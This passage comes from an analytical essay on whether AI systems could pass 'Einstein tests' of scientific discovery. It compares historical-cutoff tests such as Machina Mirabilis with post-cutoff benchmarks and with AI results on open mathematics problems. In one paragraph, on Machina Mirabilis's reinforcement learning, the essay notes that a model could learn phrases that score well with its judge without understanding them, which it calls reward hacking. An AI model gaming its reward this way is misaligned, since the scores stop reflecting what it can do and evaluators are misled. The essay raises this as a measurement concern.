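| The relevant facts | "Consider also that all bodies fall alike, and that light has the same speed for every observer." | Seeing what these facts have to do with each other |
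| Suspect assumptions | "Perhaps gravity is not a force, or space is not flat." | Working out what to put in their place |
| A thought experiment | "What would a physicist notice in a closed lift accelerating through empty space?" | Drawing the conclusion and finding the mathematics |

Telling a system to work on gravity already gives away part of the discovery. *Einstein, Churchill, and AI* (Leslie, 2026) attributes Einstein's choice of problem to his conviction that the universe could not have one set of rules for gravity and another for electromagnetism. Newton's theory gave him little other reason to look for a replacement. But special relativity conflicts with Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and Poincaré, Minkowski, Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström also looked for a way to reconcile the two. The instruction would therefore give away more at a 1904 cutoff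 than at a 1911 one.

Hints such as the Mercury anomaly can also mislead a system. The anomaly had been known since 1859, and most attempts to explain it were wrong. Astronomers searched for a hidden planet, Vulcan. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which gives the right orbit for Mercury but explains nothing else. A system given only the anomaly could reasonably settle for an explanation like Hall's.

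Choosing the relevant facts takes much of the insight that the test is supposed to measure. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, gives the example of William Farr, who found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak fell with height above the Thames. Farr believed that bad air collected in low places, so he organised his records around air. The low districts were also closest to the contaminated river. Nobody had thought to record the water supply, so an examiner who included it among the relevant facts would have pointed to the cause.

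With the last two kinds of help, the examiner supplies the idea and the system develops it. Asking whether time is absolute reveals most of what Einstein added to Lorentz and Poincaré, and the lift thought experiment leads directly to the equivalence principle. Benrimoh and colleagues would permit the unsolved problems of the period but not the facts that only hindsight picks out, so the most help their test allows is the anomaly. If a project supplies more in its prompts, as Machina Mirabilis could, its results support a correspondingly weaker conclusion.

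The examiner may also help the AI without noticing. In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote a program that appeared to rediscover prime numbers from simple ideas. Djajadikerta reports that many of its discoveries were already implicit in the way Lenat had represented mathematics in the program.

Help makes any system more likely to pass, so the more help it gets, the weaker a pass is as evidence of ability and the stronger a failure is as evidence of a weakness. A system that is given Einstein's lift thought experiment and still cannot reach the equivalence principle has shown a clear weakness. Producing nothing from only a library and no question shows much less, because nearly everyone would do the same. Examiners could therefore learn more by starting with no question, adding one kind of help at a time and recording when the system succeeds.

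### Marking a theory that history rejected

A system given the problem of light and motion might answer with Lorentz's theory, including the aether. That theory made the same predictions as special relativity once Poincaré had corrected some remaining errors in June 1905. Benrimoh and colleagues require a solution "formally equivalent" to the historical one, and if that means the same equations and predictions, Lorentz's theory passes. In that case, a system with an early 1905 cutoff could pass by correcting a paper in its training data.

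If the examiners insist that the system abandon the aether, they are grading it on a preference that no experiment could settle. There are good reasons to prefer Einstein's theory. He derived from two postulates what Lorentz had assembled from several assumptions, and his postulates apply to all of physics, not only to electromagnetism. Djajadikerta adds that the two theories at first explained the data about equally well, but that Einstein's proved far more fruitful, leading to E = mc². Examiners could test for fruitfulness by asking the system what else follows from its theory. But it was hard to see in 1905, and that year Walter Kaufmann announced that his measurements of fast electrons contradicted the formula that Lorentz and Einstein shared. Physicists later came to distrust those measurements, but a careful reader of the literature in 1906 might have rejected special relativity.

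Nordström's theory of gravity is a harder case, because it makes different predictions, which are wrong. Nordström proposed two versions, in 1912 and 1913. The second agreed with special relativity, reduced to Newton's law for weak gravity and low speeds, and described gravity with one quantity at each point, where Einstein and Grossmann needed ten. Einstein took it seriously as a rival.

| Theory | Extra advance of Mercury's perihelion (arcseconds per century) | Bending of starlight at the sun's edge (arcseconds) |
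|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | 0 | 0.87, if light falls as matter does |
| Newton's law with Hall's exponent | 43 | about 0.87, on the same assumption |
| *Entwurf*, 1913 | 18 | 0.87 |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |
| Observed | about 43 | 1.61 and 1.98 (in 1919) |

In 1913 neither Nordström nor Einstein could explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and nobody had measured the bending of starlight. A system that proposed Nordström's theory from the evidence of 1911 would have done excellent physics but would fail the test. Einstein would also have failed if the examiners had taken the *Entwurf* as his final answer. A graded score based on the value of an orbit, which Benrimoh and colleagues consider for some cases, would judge theories even less well. On Mercury alone, Hall's adjusted exponent would get full marks, and Nordström's theory would score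 below Newton's.

Marking against the historical answer lets examiners agree on the result, but it penalises a good theory that turned out to be false, such as Nordström's, and rewards a lucky guess. Examiners could instead mark the reasoning, checking whether the theory accounts for the facts known at the cutoff, how much it has to assume, and whether it makes predictions that could prove it wrong. This is fairer but easier to get wrong, because the examiners already know the historical answer and language models are good at writing plausible arguments for almost anything.

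The protocol of Benrimoh and colleagues partly solves this problem, because its research assistants have to supply any result that the techniques of the time could have produced. Astronomers were already planning to photograph stars during an eclipse before the First World War, so a system that proposed Nordström's theory could ask whether the Sun bends starlight, learn that it does, and start again. The examiners could then give credit for how it tested and revised its theory, as Einstein did between 1913 and 1915. This would not help with Lorentz's theory, because no experiment could distinguish it from special relativity.

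### Whether language models can make the leap

Zahavy argues that language models could not have found Einstein's assumptions. He uses Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction (generalising from observations) and abduction, and concludes that the discovery required abduction by ruling out the other two. He rules out induction because Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the observations. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce, and could have explained Mercury's orbit by assuming an extra planet.

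The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, such as matching a patient's symptoms to a known disease. He thinks they lack "manipulative abduction", which invents a new cause by acting on an imagined situation. Einstein did this when he imagined how it would feel to be inside an accelerating lift and recognised the feeling as weight. Zahavy considers language models "structurally incapable" of this step because they have no bodily experience to draw on. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for example by cutting the lift's cable.

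The claim about scarce data is historically too strong. Einstein wrote to a friend in December 1907 that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain the motion of Mercury's perihelion, and in 1913 he calculated that motion using his *Entwurf* theory. Zahavy's own account lists the theory's failure to explain it among Einstein's reasons for giving the theory up. The data helped Einstein reject a wrong theory built on the equivalence principle, although they did not suggest the principle itself.

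The argument also assumes a system that learns from measurements. Djajadikerta describes one such model, which was trained on ten million simulated solar systems and predicted orbits accurately without acquiring any representation of gravity. But a language model learns from what physicists wrote, including their complaints about theories that fitted the data. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find the conflict between Maxwell's equations and Newton's absolute time, much as it finds a bug in a program, but replies that finding a fault is not the same as repairing it. That is true, but the argument then depends on the claim that only a being with a body could have found this repair, and no longer on the scarcity of data.

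Several replies dispute that claim. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a constant. He did this without imagining any sensation. Balani and Panda, who disclaim expertise on this history, present him as responding to the absurd result that a hot body should radiate infinite energy. Historians usually tell it differently. Planck first fitted a formula to new measurements and then looked for a way to derive it. His case is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that such leaps require a body, but poor evidence that scientists can make them without data.

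Balani and Panda still think that current models lack a physical penalty that rises with the size of their errors and forces them to give up a failing rule. They cite an experiment in which a model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 100% of familiar physics problems and 17% of unfamiliar problems, while its uncertainty about the next token stayed almost the same. This shows that the model's uncertainty did not reflect how likely it was to be wrong, but not that the model was unable to propose a new hypothesis. Balani and Panda have not tested whether adding such a penalty would help.

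They also report Yong Zheng-Xin's objection that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a largely deductive route, without the thought experiment about a lift. Feynman treated gravity as the effect of a massless spin-2 particle. However, he started from quantum field theory, which did not exist in 1911, and he knew which equations he was looking for.

*Abduction Without a Body?* (Farmer, 2026) argues only that some acts of scientific abduction don't need a body. A scientist can also discover that two structures from different fields are the same, and a good diagram may be enough to reveal it. In Farmer's example, a model used a figure from work on gravitational waves to propose that the mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified this. As Farmer says, one such case would refute the claim that scientific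 abduction always requires a body. But his criteria require only that the match be absent from the prompt and its context, and a modern model's training data may have contained it.

Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, test one part of the leap, giving up a natural answer that the conditions of the problem rule out. Their simplest problem asks the system to invent a set of elements linking one input to one output. The natural answer is a set with a single element. But the conditions allow up to three elements and require an operation that moves some of them, returns them to their original places when applied twice, and leaves the linked element fixed. The only solution is a set with one fixed element and two that swap places. On a larger family of such problems, three models gave the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials. Shi and colleagues point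 out that they supplied both the conditions and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to find his own. Their result is evidence that models can give up a default answer, but the test is near the end of the range where models get the most help.

Zahavy's reasoning by elimination also works only if there are no kinds of inference beyond Peirce's three. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) treats Peirce's framework as "a starting point, not a foundation", on the grounds that none of the three alone explains where new mathematics comes from. Also, most of the evidence that Einstein's insight depended on bodily sensation comes from his own recollections, some of them from decades later.

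These objections do not settle whether a language model could have found the equivalence principle. Hassabis's version of the test would not settle it either, because a model with a 1911 cutoff could read the principle in Einstein's own words. Zahavy already accepts that models can do the deductive work, so a model that passed Hassabis's test would refute him only if he counts the move to curved spacetime as another leap. A direct test of his claim would need a corpus that ends before December 1907 and prompts that do not mention Einstein's lift thought experiment.

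## What models have done when tested across a cutoff

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis project, released in April 2026, is a small attempt to run the Einstein test. Hla trained a language model, GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then gave it evidence that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. Other researchers have tested existing models on findings published after those models' cutoffs, which avoids the cost of training a new one.

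### Machina Mirabilis

GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as talkie, and was trained on less than a tenth as much text. Levine and colleagues mention it alongside two other vintage projects, Ranke-4B and Mr. Chatterbox.

Hla trained the model in stages. After the general collection it read additional physics texts, and then it learned to answer questions from examples that modern models had written. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A modern model supplied the rewards. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which describes one of several versions, names the method as REINFORCE. Its basic rule is

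change in parameters ∝ (r − b) × ∇ log P(answer)

where r is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average of recent rewards, and ∇ log P(answer) is the direction of change that makes the answer more probable. An answer that earns more than the baseline becomes more likely, and one that earns less becomes rarer.

Hla's questions cover four problem areas, one of which is blackbody radiation, the glow of an ideal hot body. Nineteenth-century physics implied that the energy of this radiation at frequency ν and temperature T should be

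u = 8πν²kT / c³

where k is Boltzmann's constant. This grows without limit as the frequency rises, whereas the measured energy reaches a peak and then falls. The formula multiplies the number of ways the radiation can vibrate, which grows as ν², by an average energy of kT for each. Planck's assumption that energy comes in units of hν replaces kT with hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1), which becomes tiny at high frequencies.

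The blackbody prompt lists three assumptions and asks the model which of them is wrong, so a blind guess is right one time in three. Even if understanding the problem guaranteed a correct choice, a correct choice would only triple the odds that the model understands it. If someone samples five answers and looks for a good one, guessing produces at least one correct choice with probability 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%.

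The list matches the level on the ladder of help described earlier where the examiner names the suspect assumptions. A model that picks out the false one is still far from reaching Planck's formula.

Another weakness of the test is that the old theory is always at fault. According to the model card, the model has to reason through why its nineteenth-century physics fails to explain the observations. A model that had only learned to blame the accepted theory would seem perceptive every time. The test should include control questions that the accepted theory can answer, as when astronomers kept Newton's law and traced the irregular orbit of Uranus to an unknown planet, Neptune.

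The modern judge can also leak later knowledge to the model. Suppose one of the model's early answers happens to suggest that light arrives in separate portions. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that agree with modern physics, that answer earns a high reward and similar ones become more common. The model could then learn part of quantum theory from its rewards, without reading any text written after 1900. It could also learn to use phrases that score well without understanding them, which is known as reward hacking.

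The model card gives version 6 a physics score of 0.58, its peak during training, and recommends version 11 as the best performer. Picking the highest-scoring step and version makes a model look better than it would on new questions, because some of the variation in scores is luck.

Hla himself interprets the outputs cautiously. The apparent successes could come from guessing, from the prompts or from the modern models involved in training. The failures are just as hard to interpret, because a model this small, trained on error-ridden scans of old print, would struggle with physics even if its method could in principle produce a discovery. A larger model's failures would be more informative.

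### Problems with the solution removed

AInstein avoids retraining by disguising the question. Mishra and colleagues first described it as a test on landmark discoveries, but their full paper applies it to 1,214 papers accepted by ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. One model turns each paper's abstract into a problem statement that leaves out the solution. A second model proposes a solution, revises it based on its own criticism, and then submits it to an external critic, with up to 20 rounds at each stage. The median run takes only five or six model calls.

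Another model then marks the proposal. The success rate is the share of proposals that it considers feasible and complete, and the rediscovery rate is the share that also match the published approach. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the proposals, the success rate was 70% to 74% in the main results and the rediscovery rate was 17% to 19%. Two other models, Qwen-235B and Mistral-24B, had success rates of 31% to 44% and rediscovery rates of 6% to 8%.

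Mishra and colleagues take the gap between the two rates as evidence of real problem-solving. The gap does show that the model usually wasn't reciting the published solution, but it could have been recalling a different one. In one of their examples, the published paper borrowed an idea from neuroscience to make a network's confidence more accurate, while the models proposed established statistical methods. Those methods may work, but someone who had read the textbooks could propose them without much thought.

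The success rate also depends heavily on which model judges the proposals, which nobody implemented. When Mishra and colleagues changed the judge from GPT-OSS-120B to a Qwen model, GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 74% to 84% and Qwen-235B's from 44% to 67%. The rediscovery rates barely changed, probably because judging whether two methods match leaves less room for disagreement than judging whether an untried method would work.

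A blind comparison by 20 researchers, using newer problems from ICLR 2026, gives the claim some independent support. Excluding ties, the researchers preferred the models' solutions to the published ones 73.5% of the time on solving the problem and 65.2% of the time on originality, with no significant difference on feasibility. But they agreed with one another only weakly. Their agreement on whether a proposal solved the problem was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A proposal can also appear to solve a problem better than a published method because nobody has yet found where it fails.

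The models did worst when the published solution came from a distant field. One paper's method sped up AI agents by borrowing speculative execution, in which a computer processor starts work before it is certain that the result will be needed. Both models suggested routine engineering improvements instead. This failure is relevant to the Einstein test because a large part of what made relativity a discovery was connecting ideas that nobody had connected before. But these are a few chosen examples, and Mishra and colleagues concede that some of the ICLR 2025 papers may have been public before the models' cutoffs.

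### Predicting what scientists will find

Post-cutoff benchmarks use different tasks. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) test models on prediction. Their benchmark, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances made public between January 2024 and March 2026, mainly in leading journals and widely read AI papers. To limit leakage, they date each advance by its earliest appearance across several databases and remove newly coined names from the questions. Of the six models they tested, GPT-5.4 had the latest cutoff, August 2025.

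| Question | Best result on advances after the model's cutoff | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 52.6% | 50% for guessing; 57% for always answering no |
| Which of four approaches will achieve it? | 79.2% | 25% for guessing |
| How could someone achieve it? | 5.04 out of 10 | 5 counts as a pass |
| In which month will it appear? | 0.50, where 1 is exactly right | 0.58 for always giving the average date |

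The models were far better at recognising a promising approach than at predicting whether or when it would succeed. As in AInstein, the approaches they wrote themselves were plausible but did not match what the scientists did. They scored between 4.8 and 6.0 out of 10 for feasibility, but at most 3.3 for resemblance to the scientists' actual work.

One set of questions concerns a finding in mice about drugs that strengthen opioid painkillers without worsening their side effects. GPT-5.4 thought it unlikely that anyone would show this by December 2025, because so specific a result rarely appears by a set date. The result came out that month. The model's reasoning was sensible, since most findings that one could describe in such detail never appear at all. (It then answered yes to a false variant of the same claim, which was equally specific, so it did not apply the reasoning consistently.)

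The cutoff made little difference to accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was only 3.8 percentage points lower for advances after its cutoff than for earlier ones, and its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was near chance for both. If the models had been recalling the earlier advances, they should have done much better on them. Either they had retained little about the individual papers or the questions didn't elicit what they had retained. For tests like this, keeping the answer out of the training data may matter less than the designers of post-cutoff benchmarks assume.

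The comparison with the average date is limited evidence against the models, because a forecaster cannot know the average date of advances that have not yet happened. For GPT-5.4, every advance after the cutoff also falls within seven months, so guessing the average date would always be close. The models' tendency to predict dates that are too late, with median errors of 4 to 26 months, is better evidence of a fault.

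### Deriving a finding from what is already known

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can give the content of a finding. Its benchmark, DBench-Bio, uses questions based on the abstracts of new biology papers, such as how a certain drug slows stomach cancer. The first two monthly editions, for December 2025 and January 2026, have 4,231 and 3,791 questions. Models that search the literature can see only papers from before the edition's month. The AI model DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the questions and reference answers, discards poor ones and scores the responses from 1 to 5. Three biologists checked a sample of 200, and their judgments largely agreed with DeepSeek's.

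All the tested models scored low, including GPT-5.2, the best of those without tools. Searching the literature helped little by itself, but systems that alternated between reasoning and searching did better than the same models alone. Mathematical and computational biology was the hardest area. Yang and colleagues contrast these results with those from a test of established biology, on which the models that reason before answering scored above 90%. They conclude that the models rely on memory and struggle to derive anything new.

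That conclusion holds only if the findings could have been derived from existing knowledge. Yang and colleagues define discovery as logically inferring new knowledge from what is already established, but they filter questions only for being relevant, clear and central to the paper, not for whether existing knowledge implies the answer. In the stomach cancer example, the reference answer is that the drug, brusatol, breaks down an enzyme, which reduces lactate, which changes a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA, which switches off a gene needed for cell division. The model instead proposed that brusatol blocks a protein called NRF2, an effect the drug is already known for. Probably no one could have reached the reference answer without laboratory experiments.

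Other questions have the opposite problem. One asks for the main ways cancer cells evade the immune system, which would take a review article to answer. The model gave five mechanisms, including two of the four in the reference answer, and Yang and colleagues count its response as a failure through omission. A low average score across such a mix of questions could result from poor reasoning, missing experiments or a reference list that happens to contain different items.

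### Carrying out the study

In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) require models to obtain the evidence themselves. They selected 25 studies of existing public data from 404,019 biomedical records first made public between July and September 2026. The model receives a neutral question and the name of the data source. It then has up to 300 turns and 90 minutes to download the files, work out what the variables mean, choose an analysis and report an estimate. It passes if its main estimate falls inside the published 95% confidence interval or, for findings reported only as an association, if it gets the direction and statistical significance right.

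The latest cutoff declared by the developers of the eight tested models was June 2026. Li and colleagues disabled web search, restricted downloads to approved hosts, blocked the original papers and filtered the literature by date. None of the 8,071 records returned by the search tools was dated after the cutoff. They also had every model answer the same questions without data or tools, to show how much it could get from prior knowledge.

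| Model | Passed without data | Passed with data and tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.7% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.0% | 74.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 26.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.3% | 76.0% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 26.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 24.0% | 56.0% |

The first column is striking because Li and colleagues had tried to avoid findings that a model could guess. Before the final selection, they gave another model, GPT-6 Sol, only the questions from 2,131 papers. It matched the direction and significance of 83% of the findings that reported an effect, and 81% of those it said it did not know. Its numerical guesses fell inside the published confidence interval 52% of the time.

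GPT-6 Sol was right on only 16% of the studies that found no effect. Among the papers where a match was possible, about 94% reported an effect, so predicting an effect every time would be right about significance in most cases. Much of the model's success may therefore come from having learned the usual direction of such effects and journals' preference for positive results. For these papers, a correct answer to an unseen question is poor evidence of discovery.

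The second column is better evidence, but it measures only agreement with the published answer. GLM 5.3 analysed whether magnesium in the blood is related to depression and reached almost exactly the published figures. It correctly stated in its written report that there was no significant association, but it failed because it entered "negative" in the field for direction. A faulty analysis can also produce an estimate inside the interval, and Li and colleagues note that a defensible alternative analysis can produce one outside it.

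*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) covers more of a scientist's work but simulates the experiments. The benchmark turns each of 30 neuroscience papers into a network of subtopics, some of which the system must explore before others. The system proposes a subtopic, designs a study, receives the result from the original paper and decides whether to continue, repeat the study or draw conclusions. If its proposal is too unlike anything in the paper, the program rejects it and gives a hint. The first three hints are vaguer than the fourth, which reveals the next step.

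Coverage is the share of subtopics that the system visits. For each conclusion in the original paper, the system earns

p × S

where S is 1 for a correct statement, 0.6 for a partly correct one and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of the necessary results that it has seen. A correct conclusion based on half the evidence therefore earns 0.5. The five models dated from 2025. Coverage ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.35 for GPT-5, and the conclusion scores from 0.16 to 0.30.

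These scores are low partly because the models stopped early. The hints would have led any system through the whole paper if it had continued, and a system cannot earn full marks for conclusions whose evidence it never saw. GPT-5 did slightly better at its lowest reasoning setting than at its highest, so too little reasoning is unlikely to be the main problem. The test also rejects unfamiliar proposals, so a system with a better plan than the original scientists' would do worse.

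Cui found that every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its cutoff, and sees this as a sign that the models' apparent competence depends partly on memory. But dividing 30 papers into two groups leaves few in each, and the later papers may also be harder. The cutoffs are also uncertain. Cui puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's at September 2025, while Wu and colleagues put it at January 2025.

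### Historical and post-cutoff tests compared

Designers of post-cutoff benchmarks have to trust dates they cannot check, as the disagreement over Claude's cutoff shows. Developers of vintage models choose their own training data, and a gap of a century makes many leaks easy to recognise. If a vintage model mentions the Second World War, its training data plainly included later text, but a leaked preprint from last month leaves no such obvious sign. But post-cutoff benchmarks require keeping out only a few months of later writing rather than a century's worth.

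Post-cutoff benchmarks can include far more cases than historical tests, because there are few breakthroughs like relativity and each needs a suitable cutoff. If a system fails on five out of five historical cases, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, because a system with that rate fails five times in a row about 5% of the time. A benchmark of 1,000 independent questions measures a score to within about three percentage points. Some post-cutoff benchmarks are small too, though. With 25 tasks, a pass rate of 80% has a margin of about 16 points either way, so the small differences between the top three models in BioStudyBench don't show which is best.

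The questions in a post-cutoff benchmark also go out of date. Models with cutoffs after September 2026 may have seen the answers to BioStudyBench's current tasks, though Li and colleagues can generate new tasks by the same method. Yang and colleagues replace their questions every month. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so to measure progress they would have to test old and new models on the same new questions. The text used in a historical test does not go out of date, but Benrimoh and colleagues require the breakthrough to be kept secret, and once a committee has used one, later developers can prepare for it.

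A historical test requires the kind of discovery people mean when they name Einstein, while most findings in post-cutoff benchmarks are ordinary additions to a field. But the designers of a historical test know which discovery they hope to see. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) warns that this knowledge can bias how they represent the problem or analyse the data, even unconsciously, and that successful rediscovery therefore does not guarantee new scientific understanding. Designers of post-cutoff benchmarks also know the answers, although automated question-writing gives them fewer chances to adapt the problem to a particular system.

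Both designs usually give the system the question. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) describes posing the right questions, or inventing the principles that guide a new theory, as the critical skill that AI for physics still lacks. InquiTree comes closest to testing this skill because the system has to propose its own subtopics, but it earns credit only for those the original scientists pursued.

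### Weak reasoning or missing evidence

Some findings follow from what was known before, and others depend on an experiment whose result nobody could have predicted. Let s be a model's score and c the best score that anyone could get from the evidence available at the cutoff. Then

1 − s = (1 − c) + (c − s)

No one could have inferred the first part of the shortfall, 1 − c, so only the second part, c − s, is a weakness of the model. A low score gives only the sum of the two, and interpreting it requires an estimate of c.

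Wu and colleagues try to separate the two by varying what the models can look up. They compare a model that can search only material from before its cutoff with one that can search everything, and call the difference a forecasting gap. When GPT-5.4 predicted dates, this gap was 0.44, while searching the earlier material gave a gain of 0.07. But the gap includes 1 − c, because a model with unrestricted search can find the published answer. Even a perfect forecaster would have a gap if the earlier material did not determine the date.

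The study's comparison of GPT-4o with people is more useful. On 100 advances in AI, people given the same search results as GPT-4o chose the right approach 67% of the time, against 40% for the model, and answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, against 52.5%. This suggests that the evidence allowed better predictions than GPT-4o made. However, the people took part after many of the advances had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but they could still have known how the field had developed. GPT-4o was also far from the strongest model in the study, so the result does not show that people predict better than newer models.

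BioStudyBench comes closest to separating the two parts, because it gives the same model the same question with and without data. GPT-6 Astra failed 49% of the tasks without data and 5% with data, a reduction of about nine-tenths. Qwen3.8 27B failed 76% without data and 44% with it. Astra had mostly lacked information, but Qwen also had trouble with the analysis. Neither DBench-Bio nor AInstein includes this comparison, and the reference answers in DBench-Bio suggest that c may be well below 1 there.

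One advantage of the historical design is that we know the correct inference was possible, because one person did reach general relativity from the evidence of 1915. For most findings in a post-cutoff benchmark, nobody has shown that they could have been inferred from earlier evidence. Benrimoh and colleagues exclude discoveries that depended on luck. Designers of post-cutoff benchmarks could apply a similar rule by asking specialists to predict each result before it is published and keeping the questions that at least some of them get right for good reasons.

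## Creativity and generality as separate properties

A system that passed an Einstein test with no trace of relativity in its training data would meet the usual definition of creativity, because it would have produced something new and valuable. Hassabis wants the test to reveal general intelligence, which is a different property, so his inference works only if a system cannot be creative without being generally intelligent.

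Creativity requires value as well as novelty. A well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in an order that no pack has been in before, but the order has no value, so shuffling is not creative. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden added that creative ideas are surprising, and she distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolchild who works out unaided that there are infinitely many prime numbers is creative only in the personal sense. A system that passed an Einstein test would also be creative only in that sense, because Einstein had already made the discovery.

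Boden described three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a small solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something nobody had noticed within accepted rules, such as a new theorem in Euclid's geometry. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as when nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and obtained the geometry of curved spaces. One discovery can be of several kinds. Special relativity combined existing equations with a general principle and also changed the rules of physics by giving up absolute time.

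Generality is competence, or the ability to acquire it, across a wide range of different tasks. A system is more general the more kinds of task it can handle, even if its performance on each is ordinary.

### Each property without the other

Almost every adult has general intelligence by any ordinary standard. An office worker can learn a new job, bring up children, argue about politics and mend a bicycle after watching somebody else do it. Almost every adult would also fail an Einstein test, and so would most professional physicists. The leading physicists of 1911 had the same literature as Einstein, and several of them were looking for a new theory of gravity. General intelligence therefore does not guarantee the creativity that the test requires. (People are creative in Boden's personal sense all the time, when they make up a joke or an excuse. What most of them lack is creativity on a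 historic scale.)

A system can also be creative without being general. DeepMind's AlphaGo could only play Go, but its surprising move 37 was new and helped to win the game. Wolf's objection to the move shows only that its creativity was exploratory rather than transformational.

AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists use its predictions for proteins whose shape nobody has measured, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The definition sets no condition on how a system reaches its result, so AlphaFold can count as creative even if it only calculates. Anyone who wants to add such a condition can still use AlphaGo as the example.

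Psychologists have measured the correlation between creativity and intelligence in people. They often test creativity through divergent thinking, by asking for many answers to an open question, such as unusual uses for a brick, and scoring the number of answers or their originality. In 2005 Kyung Hee Kim pooled 447 correlations between creativity tests and IQ, from 21 studies with 45,880 participants, and found an average of 0.17. In 2021 Gerwig and colleagues pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies and found 0.25. They attribute the increase to correcting for unreliable measurement. The correlation was higher, at 0.31 to 0.37, in studies that gave the task as a formal test, told people to be creative and scored originality.

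These relationships are weak. With a correlation of 0.25, someone with a higher IQ than 84% of people would on average score higher than about 60% of people on divergent thinking. But the studies support the separation only a little, because listing uses for a brick is very different from devising a theory of gravity, and every participant was a human with general intelligence. A correlation among people cannot show whether a system without general intelligence could be highly creative, and AlphaGo is better evidence on that.

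### Open problems and general-purpose models

AlphaGo and AlphaFold are clearly not general intelligences. But in 2026, language models built for general use began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about when one set of polynomial formulas can reverse another. He said he had found it using the company's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August.

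At least some of this work was valuable to other mathematicians. Quanta Magazine reports that one of the solutions from before August used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

Such announcements don't reveal how often the models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures this with a controlled test. Its problems come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open, which gave 68 conjectures.

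Each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It worked without human guidance or internet access and had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none.

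Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money, and it resolved three more problems. One was a question that Erdős dated to 1931, about sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, and its largest member is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest member was only about 0.22 times 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that this fraction could not fall below some positive constant, but Astra proved that it can get arbitrarily close to zero.

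The pattern of successes suggests luck played a limited part. Astra succeeded in all six of its attempts at one conjecture and all four at another. It also made 172 attempts at 56 of the conjectures it never resolved. Its success rate over all these attempts was about 7%. If every attempt had that chance of success, six successes in six attempts would happen about once in seven million tries. Evidently, Astra could resolve a few of the conjectures but not most of them. It found three different arguments on one of the easier ones.

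According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems anywhere had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from one OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

An open problem has no published solution for an AI to recall, but Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solving one may not require a significant new idea. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed, and experts can need time to tell whether a solution is more than that. Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that their benchmark tests solving problems but not finding them, which is harder in much of mathematics.

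### The Riemann hypothesis

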